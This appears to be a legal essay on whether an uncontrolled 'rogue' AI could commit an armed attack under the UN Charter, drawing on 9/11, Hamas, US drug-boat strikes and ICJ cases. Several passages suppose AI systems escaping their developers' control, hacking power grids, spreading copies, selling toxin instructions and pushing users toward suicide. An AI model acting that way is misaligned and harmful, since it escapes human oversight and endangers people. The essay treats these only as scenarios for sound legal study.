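# Whether an AI system that no one controls could count as an armed attacker in international law

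## The rules on force and the two questions about a rogue AI

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, forbids states to use force against one another but preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. It is unsettled whether an AI system that no person or state controls could commit an armed attack, partly because states still disagree about whether a private armed group can. The answer affects whether a state under attack from such a system may bomb or disable a data centre in a country that has done it no wrong.

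### What the Charter forbids and what it preserves

Article 2(4) of the Charter is the prohibition. All members must refrain, "in their international relations", from the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". States stand at both ends of this rule: they owe the duty, and they enjoy its protection. A drug cartel that shells a border town commits crimes, but it does not breach Article 2(4). As Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, explain, the prohibition reaches private conduct only where the law treats that conduct as a state's own. (*Jus ad bellum* is the lawyers' name for the rules on when states may resort to force.)

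Under Article 51, nothing in the Charter impairs a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The right lasts until the Security Council, the body with primary responsibility for peace, has taken the necessary measures, and a state that relies on the right must report to the Council immediately. The article specifies that the attack must be against a member state, but it does not specify who must carry it out.

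Article 51 of the UN Charter doesn't specify who the attacker must be, but treaty drafters of the period sometimes did. The Rio Treaty, a mutual-defence pact that American states signed in 1947, covers "an armed attack by any State against an American State". The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, quoted that clause in *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), which still supplies the usual test for an armed attack. The difference in wording doesn't settle much. The omission in Article 51 can be read as leaving room for other kinds of attacker, or as a sign that in 1945 nobody saw a need to specify that attackers were states.

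### How grave an attack has to be

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. When Nicaragua sued, the United States argued that it was helping El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica defend themselves, mainly against Nicaragua's alleged supply of weapons to rebels in El Salvador. The Court therefore had to decide what an armed attack is. A United States reservation prevented it from applying the Charter directly, so it ruled on customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. It found that custom and the Charter have essentially the same rules on the use of force.

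The International Court of Justice separated armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms according to an operation's "scale and effects". For an armed band, the Court asked whether the same operation would have been classified as an armed attack or as "a mere frontier incident" if regular troops had carried it out. A full invasion is plainly an armed attack. An armed border patrol that enters a neighbour's territory, an example from Nolte and Randelzhofer's (2012) commentary *Article 51*, may well breach Article 2(4) without being an armed attack.

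This leaves a gap in which a state that suffers unlawful force below the threshold may use force on its own territory and take the matter to the Security Council, but may not strike back across the border. Nolte and Randelzhofer concede that this can leave a state without fully effective protection, but they defend the gap, arguing that small clashes escalate and that a promise to respond proportionately is too vague to prevent that. The United States rejects the gap and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence. In a survey of national positions on cyber operations, Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this view in that context.

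The same test applies to cyber operations. The Court held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules apply whatever weapon an attacker uses, and states have since focused on consequences. Schmitt and Pakkam report New Zealand's example of an armed attack, which is cyber activity that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor, causing serious damage and loss of life. Norway mentions an operation that brings down an aircraft. A denial of service that makes a system temporarily unavailable falls well below the threshold, and Schmitt and Pakkam doubt that states would treat it even as a use of force.

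States disagree about many cases between the reactor and the blocked website. Singapore would count a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack. France alone has said unambiguously that economic damage can be enough by itself, while the Netherlands sees no international consensus on attacks that have very serious consequences but cause no deaths or physical damage. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that hostile code is more likely to stop things working than to physically destroy them. An AI system that acts through networks would probably do much of its harm in this disputed range.

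Two further details of the test are harder to apply when the attacker might be software. First, the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, would add small related incidents together if a single originator, or several acting in concert, carried them out. It is not obvious whether a thousand running copies of one AI model are one originator, several acting in concert, or neither. Second, some states consider more than consequences. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, France includes the nature of the instigator among its criteria for a use of force that does no physical damage, and the United States includes the actor's intent among the factors for both a use of force and an armed attack. Such factors would probably not matter if the physical harm were severe enough, but in a closer case a state would have to decide what counts as a computer program's intent.

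### Armed bands before 2001

Private armed bands attacked states long before 2001, and lawyers responded by looking for a state behind the band. The standard text was Article 3(g) of the Definition of Aggression, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. It covers the sending of mercenaries or other irregular fighters against another state, by or on behalf of a state, if their violence is as grave as an attack by regular forces. It also covers a state's "substantial involvement therein". The drafters were defining aggression for the Security Council's purposes and, as Nolte and Randelzhofer show from the negotiating record, did not mean to define "armed attack". In *Nicaragua* the Court nonetheless took Article 3(g) to reflect customary law on what an armed attack includes.

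The International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to the Salvadoran rebels would not have been an armed attack by Nicaragua, even if its government had taken part and even at the peak of the flow. The Court accepted that arms had passed intermittently through Nicaragua to the rebels between July 1979 and early 1981, but it was not satisfied that the government was responsible. Such help can still be unlawful. The Court found that the American arming and training of the contras involved a threat or use of force against Nicaragua, and it rejected the plea of self-defence. Merely giving the contras money was an unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Nolte and Randelzhofer think the judgment is now too narrow. They find it hard to see why a state that trains a group, arms it and gives it a safe haven after its attacks has participated less than one that simply sends the group.

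Attribution, a related but separate idea, is the legal step by which conduct counts as the act of a state. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, one of the contra forces, but the Court still held the contras responsible for their own acts and the United States responsible only for its own conduct. To attribute the contras' acts to the United States, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the alleged abuses took place.

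Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, reads effective control as requiring a state contribution so indispensable that it amounts to causing the attack. He distinguishes this from Article 3(g), under which a substantially involved state participates in an attack without being its direct author. He objects on practical grounds that if self-defence depends on attribution, most victims of private attacks cannot lawfully respond with force. This was already a concern when the Security Council responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by affirming the right of self-defence, in resolutions 1368 and 1373, without naming a state as the attacker.

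### Limits on the reply

A state that suffers an armed attack may respond with force only if that force is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if the state cannot effectively stop the attack by other means, and proportionate if it does not exceed what stopping the attack requires. In *Nicaragua*, the American case would have failed on necessity even if there had been an armed attack, because the danger had largely passed when the United States acted, several months after El Salvador's government had completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981.

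According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, self-defence must not serve to punish or deter, though ending an attack may take considerably more force than the attacker used. The response need not be in kind, so a state may answer a cyber attack with missiles if nothing less would stop it. They add that proportionality may sometimes require a state to use only electronic means if it has the technical capacity, which would be a serious constraint where the attacker is itself a program. They also put the burden of proof on the state claiming self-defence, which must show that the attack is still going on. This is often hard to determine with cyber attacks.

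### What makes an AI system rogue

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts harmfully, that no person or state directs, and that its developer cannot stop. The system need not be conscious, hate anyone or understand what it is doing. The harm can also fall far short of an armed attack under Article 51, so an AI system that empties bank accounts could meet the definition.

An autonomous weapon that a state has deployed is a different case. Suppose an army launches a drone that selects its own targets. Soldiers don't choose the individual strikes, but the army chose to send the drone, and an army is an organ of its state. Tsagourias notes that when state organs carry out an armed attack, the state is the attack's direct author, so no one else's conduct needs to be imputed to the state. If the drone's strikes are grave enough, the state that launched it is the attacker, even though the drone picked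 the targets.

The definition also excludes a system that its operator, the person or body that runs it, can still switch off. For example, a company's AI agent might break into a foreign power grid although nobody at the company told it to. If the victim state can end the harm by asking the company's engineers to shut the agent down, force is hard to describe as necessary. If the company can stop the agent but refuses, a human decision is keeping the attack going, and the problem becomes a more familiar one about people and the state that governs them. The boundary also depends on how quickly the operator can regain control. If that takes three days and the system can wreck a grid in an hour, the victim is not much better off than if there were no operator.

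### Authorship and territory

No state directs a rogue AI, so its acts are not attributable to a state through effective control. Article 3(g) applies only if a state sent the system out or was substantially involved in what it did. The remaining question is whether the system itself can be the author of an armed attack.

Lawyers have read the missing words in Article 51 in at least three ways, none of them devised for this case:

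- On the state-only reading, an armed attack must come from a state, directly or by attribution. Nolte and Randelzhofer prefer this view, though with looser rules of attribution than the Court applied to the contras.
- On the group reading, organised armed groups can commit one too. Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whom Schmitt and Pakkam quote, write in this spirit of a cyber act "attributable to a State or organized armed group". Whether software could be such a group is a puzzle of its own.
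- On the event reading, an armed attack is a fact, whoever or whatever causes it. Tsagourias defends self-defence against an attack "as a factual occurrence, irrespective of its perpetrator". He is writing about bodies such as Hamas and Hezbollah, so the extension to machines would be someone else's step.

The other question is whether an armed attack by a rogue AI would be enough to permit force inside another state. The system runs on hardware in some country, whose government may have known nothing about it. A missile that hits the data centre also hits that country, which Article 2(4) protects. Proving that the system attacked one state does not by itself justify using force on another state's territory. With armed groups, some governments justify such force through the "unwilling or unable" test. They argue that a victim state may act where the territorial state will not or cannot stop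 the attacker.

Much of the legal difficulty arises when the AI runs on servers outside the victim state. If the servers are in the victim state's own territory, that state can cut their power or destroy them without using force against another state, so it does not need to rely on Article 51.

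## The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the groups treated as attackers since

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the militant network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. No state's armed forces took part. On the state-only reading, the United States could claim self-defence only if it connected the hijackers to a state. Few governments objected when it invoked self-defence, but it is hard to say what legal proposition they were accepting because the documents from that autumn are consistent with at least two.

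### What states accepted in the autumn of 2001

The day after the attacks, the Security Council adopted *Security Council Resolution 1368 (2001)*, which condemned them and classed them, like any act of international terrorism, as a threat to international peace and security. Its preamble recognised the right of individual or collective self-defence "in accordance with the Charter". The resolution did not name al-Qaeda, the Taliban (which then ruled most of Afghanistan) or any state, and it did not use the words "armed attack".

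This silence is ambiguous. The members may have left the attacker out because its identity did not matter to them, or because they did not know it yet, since nobody had formally established who was responsible by 12 September. The phrase about the Charter is also circular, because a lawyer who thinks that Article 51 covers only attacks by states can accept a right of self-defence "in accordance with the Charter" without changing their mind. The best reply is that the Council was writing a short text about a terrorist attack, and mentioning self-defence would have been odd if the right could not apply.

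Sixteen days later the Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which again referred to self-defence in the preamble and went no further on the use of force. It did demand much more of states. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows it to bind every member, the Council ordered them to criminalise fundraising for terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny terrorists safe haven and stop them using national territory against other countries. It also barred governments from giving terrorists any support, "active or passive", and repeated an older principle that a state must not acquiesce in organised activities on its soil directed towards terrorist acts in another state.

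A government that tolerates a training camp therefore breaches its duties. That breach is not necessarily an armed attack, and the Council did not treat it as one. The duties also presuppose people, such as donors, recruits and holders of identity papers. If a rogue AI is running unnoticed in a commercial data centre, the local government is not acquiescing in its activities.

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. In the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001), issued on 12 September, NATO's governments agreed that Article 5 would cover the attack if it proved to have been "directed from abroad". This condition, presumably meant to rule out home-grown terrorism, concerns where the attack came from and does not require that a foreign government ordered it.

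On 2 October, after a classified American briefing, NATO's Secretary General, Lord Robertson, announced that the attack met the condition. In *NATO Statement* (2001), published by PBS News Hour, he described the attackers as part of a network "headed by Osama bin Laden and his key lieutenants and protected by the Taleban". He did not claim that the Taliban had ordered the attack or known of the plan.

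The United States and Britain began military operations in Afghanistan on 7 October and sent the Security Council the reports that Article 51 requires. Ambassador John Negroponte wrote in the American report, the *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), that American forces were acting in self-defence after "armed attacks" on the country, and that al-Qaeda, with the Taliban's support, had played a central role in the attacks. He wrote that the attacks and the continuing threat had "been made possible by the decision of the Taliban regime" to let al-Qaeda use its territory as a base, and that the regime had refused to change that policy despite every American and international effort. American forces were striking al-Qaeda's training camps and the Taliban's military installations. Negroponte admitted that much was still unknown, and warned that self-defence might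 require action against "other organizations and other States".

Stewart Eldon, Britain's chargé d'affaires at the UN, signed the British letter, which the UN's library holds in Spanish as *Carta de fecha 7 de octubre de 2001 dirigida al Presidente* (2001). Eldon put more weight on al-Qaeda itself, which he said could carry out major attacks, had claimed earlier ones, and had declared that it aimed to kill American citizens and attack America's allies. He said Britain was using force against al-Qaeda and the Taliban regime that supported it to prevent further attacks from the same source.

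The British government had presented its evidence to Parliament three days earlier. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates, it told members that the Taliban gave bin Laden a safe haven, let al-Qaeda train and plan freely, and guarded its stockpiles of drugs. Bin Laden in turn supplied the Taliban with troops, arms and money for their civil war and had representatives in their military command.

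Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, responded to the bombing by recalling that the Council had reaffirmed the right of self-defence, according to the American government's information service in *U.N. Secretary-General Affirms U.S. Right to Self-Defense* (2001). Canada reported its own measures to the Council in a letter dated 24 October. The UN's summary of the letter, *Letter dated 24 October 2001 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2001), refers to "armed attacks in the United States" and to NATO's invocation of Article 5.

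### A private attacker or a guilty host

On one reading, states accepted self-defence against a state that had harboured terrorists. This explains why the United States could bomb the Taliban's military installations, which is not obvious if al-Qaeda alone was the attacker. It also fits what other bodies declared at the time. The UN General Assembly resolved that those who harboured the perpetrators would be held accountable, and the Organization of American States called them "equally complicit", as Tsagourias recounts.

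However, the Taliban's conduct, as the allies described it, does not meet the test in *Nicaragua*, because providing a safe haven and permission to train is less than effective control of an operation. Much of the military help even went from al-Qaeda to the Taliban. Lawyers who favour the harbouring account therefore need a looser rule. Some argue that states created a special rule of attribution in 2001, under which a state that harbours a group is responsible for the group's attacks. Tsagourias considers it unsettled whether such a rule exists. He adds that the United States may instead have been relying on the Taliban's "substantial involvement" under Article 3(g).

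If the harbouring account is right, more states became responsible for private violence after 2001, but private attackers themselves remained outside Article 51. This change would help the victim of a rogue AI only if a government had knowingly sheltered the system.

On the other reading, states accepted self-defence against al-Qaeda itself. Robertson's statement supports this, since he declared NATO's condition satisfied by pointing to a private network. So does Negroponte's warning about "other organizations and other States", which names both as possible targets. Negroponte also never accused Afghanistan of the attack, only the Taliban regime, which just three governments had ever recognised as the country's rulers. On this reading, al-Qaeda was the attacker, and force inside Afghanistan was necessary because the Taliban would not stop it.

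The group account seems to fit the wording somewhat better, but the harbouring account fits the bombing better. The events can't settle which is right, because a private group had carried out the attack and a regime was openly protecting it. Governments could support the American response without deciding which of these facts made it lawful, and most had no reason to decide. The International Court of Justice later declined to treat the two resolutions as settling the question.

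### Which of al-Qaeda's features mattered

A rogue AI would lack much of what made al-Qaeda recognisable as an attacker. It would have running copies instead of leaders and members, and it might have no declared aim. The country that houses its servers might not know it is there. The documents of 2001 did not all rely on the same features of al-Qaeda.

| Feature | Security Council | NATO, 2 October | American letter | British letter |
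| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | None named | Bin Laden and his lieutenants | None named | Bin Laden |
| Members | Only "terrorist groups" in general | Individuals in a worldwide network | An organisation that trains "agents of terror" | A terrorist organisation |
| Declared aim | None | None | None, though the attacks were designed to kill as many people as possible | To kill Americans and attack their allies |
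| A host that knew | None named, but a general duty to deny safe haven | The Taliban, as protectors | The Taliban, by a deliberate decision | The Taliban, as supporters |

Only Eldon relied on a declared aim, and al-Qaeda's announcements of it seem to have served as evidence that more attacks were likely. Britain had to show this because self-defence must not be revenge for an attack that is over. A state attacked by an AI system could try to prove the same thing from the system's logs, or from the fact that copies of it were still breaking into power stations.

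Having leaders and members made the group behind the attacks easier to identify. Investigators linked the hijackers to a known network, so it was clear whom to fight. If software caused the damage, investigators would have to trace it to a particular model and then to the machines running that model. This might be very hard, but it is still a problem of proof.

A host government that knows about the attacker is harder to do without. Every one of these documents that names an attacker also describes such a government. Negroponte emphasised that the Taliban had decided to host al-Qaeda and had refused to reverse that decision when other governments pressed them to. A government that learned an hour ago about a program in a rented server hall on its territory has no such policy to reverse, and may well be eager to help.

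A supporter's knowledge of an attack matters even under proposals that give the victim more room to use force. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against private groups. One of them, which Tsagourias quotes, would allow force against those who take a direct part in attacks by providing "material support essential to the attacks". A data centre that supplies a rogue AI with electricity and processors provides essential support, because the AI cannot run without them. But it is strange to say that a company takes a direct part in an attack when it thinks it is renting servers to an ordinary customer. Tsagourias objects that Bethlehem left it unclear whether the supporter counts as an attacker.

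The word *directed* in NATO's formula is also hard to apply to a rogue AI. Robertson found that someone had directed the attack from abroad, but a rogue AI by definition has no director, unless the system can be said to direct itself. Nobody needed to ask in 2001 whether self-direction would be enough.

### Hamas and the attack without a state sponsor

States used force against private groups on foreign soil both before and after 2001. From 1993 Iran complained to the Security Council that Iraq was giving Kurdish groups training, money and sanctuary, but when Iran used force it said it was acting against the groups and not against Iraq. Israel likewise said in 2006 that it was fighting Hezbollah and not Lebanon. Tsagourias takes this pattern as evidence against the idea that a state becomes the attacker by harbouring an armed group. The evidence is useful but not overwhelming, because a government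 may spare its neighbour's army for diplomatic or military reasons unrelated to its view of Article 51.

Some legal texts have also moved towards treating groups as possible attackers. In 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered it at least tenable that attacks by non-state actors can trigger the right of self-defence. It reasoned that the right exists so that states can defend themselves until the Security Council acts, and that past threats came from other states merely because of the historical circumstances.

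The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 tested these ideas in a case without a sponsor like the Taliban. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, led an assault on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and took around 250 hostages. Its scale and effects were plainly grave enough for an armed attack, but anyone who requires the attacker to be a state has difficulty identifying one.

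Tsagourias goes through the possibilities using the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of the rules on attribution:

- A state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The available information does not show that any state, Iran included, stood in that relation to Hamas on 7 October.
- A state also answers for people who step in to exercise governmental authority when the official authorities have broken down. Hamas did govern Gaza, but it had done so for years, and it had itself driven out the Palestinian Authority, the internationally recognised Palestinian administration. The rule is for temporary emergencies that call for someone to fill the gap.
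- Finally, a state may adopt private conduct as its own afterwards. The Palestinian Authority's silence did not amount to that, and neither did the reported congratulations from Iran's president.

Hamas's attack doesn't fall under Article 3(g) either, at least as the Court has applied it, because no state was so involved that Hamas became in effect one of its organs. Tsagourias concludes that on the state-only reading Israel had no right of self-defence against the largest attack on its territory in decades, and he regards this as a reason to reject the reading. A defender of the state-only reading could answer that an unwelcome result doesn't prove what the law is, and that Israel would still have any state's powers to repel an incursion and police its own territory.

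Governments argued less about whether Hamas could be an attacker than about where Israel was fighting. The leaders of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy promised on 9 October to support Israel's efforts to defend itself. Russia's ambassador told the General Assembly some weeks later that an occupying power has no right of self-defence in the territory it occupies. That argument depends on the status of Gaza, and its strength would be the same if a state had attacked Israel from there, so it has little bearing on which kinds of attacker Article 51 covers.

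Anyone who accepts that Israel could invoke Article 51 in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October accepts that a state can act in self-defence even when no other state is responsible for the attack. But Hamas was about as organised as a non-state actor can be. It had political leaders, a military wing with a chain of command, a published programme, and a territory that it ran. In some ways it was closer to a state than al-Qaeda had been. The case therefore supports dropping the requirement of a state sponsor, but it does not help settle whether a rogue AI, with no people in it, could count as an armed attacker.

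### The drug boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces fired a missile at a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. The strike began a continuing campaign in which the United States has described drug traffickers in terms used for armed groups. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported at least 248 deaths after a strike on 5 December 2026. Counts differ slightly. After the strike of 30 November, the 73rd that the military had disclosed, the Associated Press had counted 246 deaths and the news agency UPI 249, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The military called the six people killed that day "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names or nationalities, and the Associated Press noted that the administration has offered little evidence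 for such claims.

The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* quotes the administration's central legal claim, which is that the cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations are "non-state armed groups" whose "actions constitute an armed attack against the United States". This is the group reading, in nearly the same terms that lawyers developed for al-Qaeda.

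The administration also says that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that their smugglers are "unlawful combatants", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KION. This claim is separate from self-defence. In an armed conflict, the laws of war apply, and they allow a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. The administration needs both claims because self-defence alone would not make every person on a smuggler's boat a lawful target.

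The detailed reasoning is in an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion was still secret in June 2026, when a federal court in New York heard arguments for its release (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, 2026). The Intercept (2025) described some of its contents. The government's lawyers treat the drugs on the boats as military objectives, so they count the deaths of civilians on board as collateral damage, to be weighed against the military advantage of destroying the cargo. They also argue that the United States is acting in collective self-defence of several Latin American countries.

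That last argument is weak on its face. Collective self-defence requires a request from the state under attack, as Tsagourias points out, and some of the strikes have killed citizens of the countries the United States says it is defending. In October 2025 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, accused American officials of murder. Later that month Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for the strikes to stop. He described drug trafficking as a matter for law enforcement, in which officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life. The ACLU lists members of Congress from across the political spectrum and former officials of both parties among the other critics.

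Most of these objections would remain even if everyone accepted the group reading. If a cartel is an organised armed group and such groups can commit armed attacks, the strikes still need an attack to respond to. Cartels use a great deal of violence, but a boat carrying cocaine in international waters is not firing on anyone. The case for the strikes depends on treating the deaths of people who later take the drugs as the effects of an armed attack.

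There is some case for treating fentanyl trafficking as an armed attack. Overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, many times the toll of 11 September, and traffickers know that their product kills. States also accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack because of its consequences, such as deaths, so someone might ask why a shipment of fentanyl cannot.

Drug trafficking is probably not an armed attack, because scale and effects measure how grave a use of force is, and selling something is not a use of force. Code that disables a reactor's cooling system causes the disaster more or less directly, whatever the victims do, whereas a shipment of drugs kills only after dealers have distributed it and users have chosen to take it. The trafficker also wants customers to stay alive and keep buying. The Court's comparison with regular troops supports this distinction. If a foreign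 navy smuggled cocaine to willing buyers in Florida, the United States would have a serious grievance and might well call the smuggling an unlawful intervention, but few lawyers would call it an armed attack. Hardly anyone would hesitate to use that term if the same navy poisoned Miami's water supply.

Earlier texts that link crime and terrorism also do not go as far as the American position. In Resolution 1373 the Security Council noted the "close connection" between international terrorism and illicit drugs, and concluded that states should coordinate their efforts better. The African Union's 2005 pact on common defence comes closer, because its definition of aggression, as Tsagourias quotes it, covers a state's support for "organized trans-national criminal groups". But the groups' hostile acts must be as grave as the other forms of aggression the pact lists, and its wording on harbouring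 criminals refers to *violent* transnational crimes.

Critics also worry about how far the argument could extend. Harrison, a former Defense Department lawyer now at the International Crisis Group, told CNN in a remark carried by KION that by this logic the administration could treat "any small, medium or big group" that traffics drugs into the country as an attacker and respond with lethal force. The same logic could also apply to makers of counterfeit medicines, or to anyone else who knowingly exports a product that kills.

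It is also hard to maintain that missile strikes on the boats meet the requirement of necessity. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* points out that the United States has treated stopping drug shipments as a law enforcement mission since the Reagan administration. Coast guards board boats, seize cargo and arrest crews. In the first strike, American forces fired again after forty-one minutes at two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The survivors could not have been carrying on any attack the boat was supposed to be part of.

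The dispute matters for AI mainly because it concerns which kinds of harm can count as the effects of an armed attack. A rogue AI might kill people by shutting down hospitals' electricity, which resembles the reactor case. It might also cause deaths through other people's choices, for example by selling instructions for making a toxin or talking vulnerable users into suicide. If overdose deaths are not the effects of an armed attack, deaths caused this way would often not be either, however many there were. The harm would have to come from an act that would count as force if soldiers had done it.

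The boat strikes do not help settle the question of territory, because the United States has carried them out in international waters, where no other state's land is at stake. They do show that the label "armed group" can establish little by itself. The administration readily identified groups, but its case is weakest on whether there was an attack, which the group reading does not address.

With a rogue AI the difficulty would often be reversed. If software crashed a country's power grid in winter and hundreds of people died, many governments would accept that the harm was grave enough for an armed attack, but they would disagree about whether any group had carried it out. State practice since 2001 offers very little guidance on this. Al-Qaeda, Hamas and the cartels differ in their aims, relations with governments and level of violence, but they all consist of people who joined an organisation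 and can leave it, surrender or stand trial. Governments have never had to decide whether an armed group must have such members, or whether every armed group so far just happens to have had them. A victim state could argue by analogy that a thousand coordinated copies of an AI model are organised enough to count as an armed group, but a territorial state that objected could fairly reply that nobody had agreed to this in 2001 or since.

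## The Wall opinion of 2004 and the Congo judgment of 2005

Soon after 2001, the International Court of Justice twice had the chance to say whether a private group can commit an armed attack. Its 2004 Wall opinion includes a sentence that seems to limit self-defence to attacks by states. In the Congo judgment seventeen months later, the Court declined to say whether the law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. It gave very little reasoning in either case, so lawyers still disagree about what it decided.

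### Israel's barrier and paragraph 139

In the early 2000s Israel began building a barrier hundreds of kilometres long, much of it inside the occupied West Bank, to keep out Palestinian attackers. Its ambassador to the UN, Dan Gillerman, told the General Assembly in October 2003 that the barrier was consistent with the right of self-defence in Article 51. He argued that resolutions 1368 and 1373 recognised a right to use force against terrorist attacks, so they must also allow a measure that involved no force. The Assembly then asked the Court for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question. Israel disputed the Court's jurisdiction and did not argue the merits, so the judges took Israel's self-defence argument from Gillerman's speech and a summary in a report by the UN Secretary-General.

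The International Court of Justice found in *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall* (2004), known as the Wall opinion, that the barrier was unlawful where it stood on occupied land. The Court dismissed the self-defence argument in paragraph 139, which quotes Article 51 and adds five sentences.

In the Wall opinion, the judges wrote that Article 51 "thus recognizes" a right of self-defence against an "armed attack by one State against another State". By writing "thus", they presented this as a deduction from the text of Article 51, which they had just quoted, but that text identifies only the victim of the attack. They then pointed out that Israel had not attributed the violence to any foreign state.

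The judges also noted that Israel controlled the occupied territory and that, by Israel's own account, the threat came from inside it. They thought this different from the situation the Security Council had in mind in its two resolutions, so Israel "could not in any event" invoke them. They concluded that Article 51 "has no relevance in this case".

On a broad view of the holding, the Court decided that only a state can commit an armed attack, directly or by attribution. Israel's failure to blame a foreign state was then enough to defeat its argument, and its control of the territory was an additional reason. The words *also*, which introduces the point about control, and *in any event* favour this view, since judges tend to write that way when they already have a sufficient reason. Tsagourias reads the paragraph this way and disagrees with it.

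On a narrow reading, the Court decided only that Article 51 did not cover attacks that came from territory under the victim's own control and for which no foreign state was responsible. An attack by a private group from a foreign country would be a different case. The judges wrote that self-defence exists when one state attacks another, but not that it exists only then. They also distinguished the Security Council's resolutions by asking where the threat came from, which would have been pointless if no private attack could ever count. The summary at the head of the opinion gives the narrow reading a little more support. It lists the absence of a responsible foreign state alongside Israel's control of the territory, and it omits the words about one state attacking another.

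The narrow view better explains the whole paragraph, and the Court needed nothing more to reach its result, though the broad view seems the more natural reading of the sentence about states on its own.

Although Israel's argument under Article 51 failed, the judges wrote that it had "the right, and indeed the duty" to protect its citizens by lawful means. They also considered a *state of necessity*, a circumstance precluding wrongfulness that is separate from the requirement that defensive force be necessary. A state may invoke it, even if no one has attacked, when breaching a duty is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The plea failed because the judges were not convinced that building the barrier along its chosen route was the only way to protect Israel.

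### Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal

Three judges pointed out that Article 51 does not require the attack to come from a state. They drew quite different conclusions from this.

In her separate opinion, Judge Rosalyn Higgins traced the requirement to *Nicaragua*, where the Court had held that violence by irregular fighters could be an armed attack if a state had sent them. She had long had reservations about that rule but accepted, "as I must", that it stated the existing law. Tsagourias lists her among the judges who rejected the Court's view that only states can commit an armed attack. That fairly describes how she read the text but overstates her disagreement about the law in force.

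She may also have conceded more than *Nicaragua* required. The Court there had to decide whether Nicaragua had attacked its neighbours, so it had to say what connects a state to an armed band. A ruling that a state commits an armed attack by sending a band doesn't establish that a band acting alone cannot commit one.

Higgins objected more strongly to the point about territory. She could not see why an occupying power should lose the right to defend civilians at home against attacks from land it had not annexed. She also thought it inconsistent to treat Palestine as enough of an international entity to take part in the proceedings but not enough to be bound by the prohibition on armed attacks, and called this "formalism of an unevenhanded sort". She still voted to find the barrier unlawful, because she doubted that Article 51 covers non-forcible measures and because nobody had shown that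 the barrier's route was necessary and proportionate.

Pieter Kooijmans took almost the opposite view. In his separate opinion of 2004, he called the sentence about one state attacking another "undoubtedly correct" but "beside the point" as a reply to Israel. The Security Council had recognised self-defence against terrorism without ascribing the terrorism to any state. Kooijmans called this a completely new element, which the wording of Article 51 did not exclude, though he admitted that for more than fifty years lawyers had generally assumed that an armed attacker would be a state. He thought it too early to assess the legal implications.

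Kooijmans treated territory as decisive. He reasoned that self-defence, as a rule of international law, concerns international events, and these attacks came from land that the victim controlled. His opinion is therefore close to the narrow view of the holding.

Thomas Buergenthal alone voted against finding the barrier unlawful. He thought the Court lacked the facts it needed and should have declined to answer. He also rejected both of the Court's reasons on self-defence. He argued that the Charter did not make the right depend on an attack by another state, and that the Security Council had not limited its resolutions to terrorism by states. He considered Israel's control of the West Bank irrelevant because the attackers had crossed the Green Line, the 1949 armistice line, to strike Israel itself. He would have examined whether each segment of the barrier was necessary and proportionate,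 and he seriously doubted that the segments protecting Israeli settlements could meet those requirements.

### An assertion and its defence

In 2005, the *American Journal of International Law* published a set of essays on the opinion. Sean Murphy (2005), in *Self-Defense and the Israeli Wall Advisory Opinion*, treated paragraph 139 as an *ipse dixit*, a statement that rests only on the authority of whoever makes it. Iain Scobbie (2005), in *Words my Mother Never Taught Me*, defended the paragraph as well founded.

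Murphy appeals to the usual rules for interpreting treaties. Lawyers start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They turn to the negotiating records only if the meaning is still ambiguous or the result is absurd. How states have since applied the treaty can also matter, and Murphy finds no sign that the United States or other governments in the autumn of 2001 thought they first had to attribute the attacks to Afghanistan.

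He also cites the Organization of American States, whose foreign ministers declared the attacks on the United States to be attacks on all American states and so triggered the Rio Treaty. Unlike Article 51, that treaty refers to an armed attack "by any State". If its members could apply those words to al-Qaeda, Article 51, which lacks them, can hardly exclude attacks by non-state groups. But the ministers may have thought that the Taliban's part was enough to meet the treaty's wording, or may have wanted to show solidarity.

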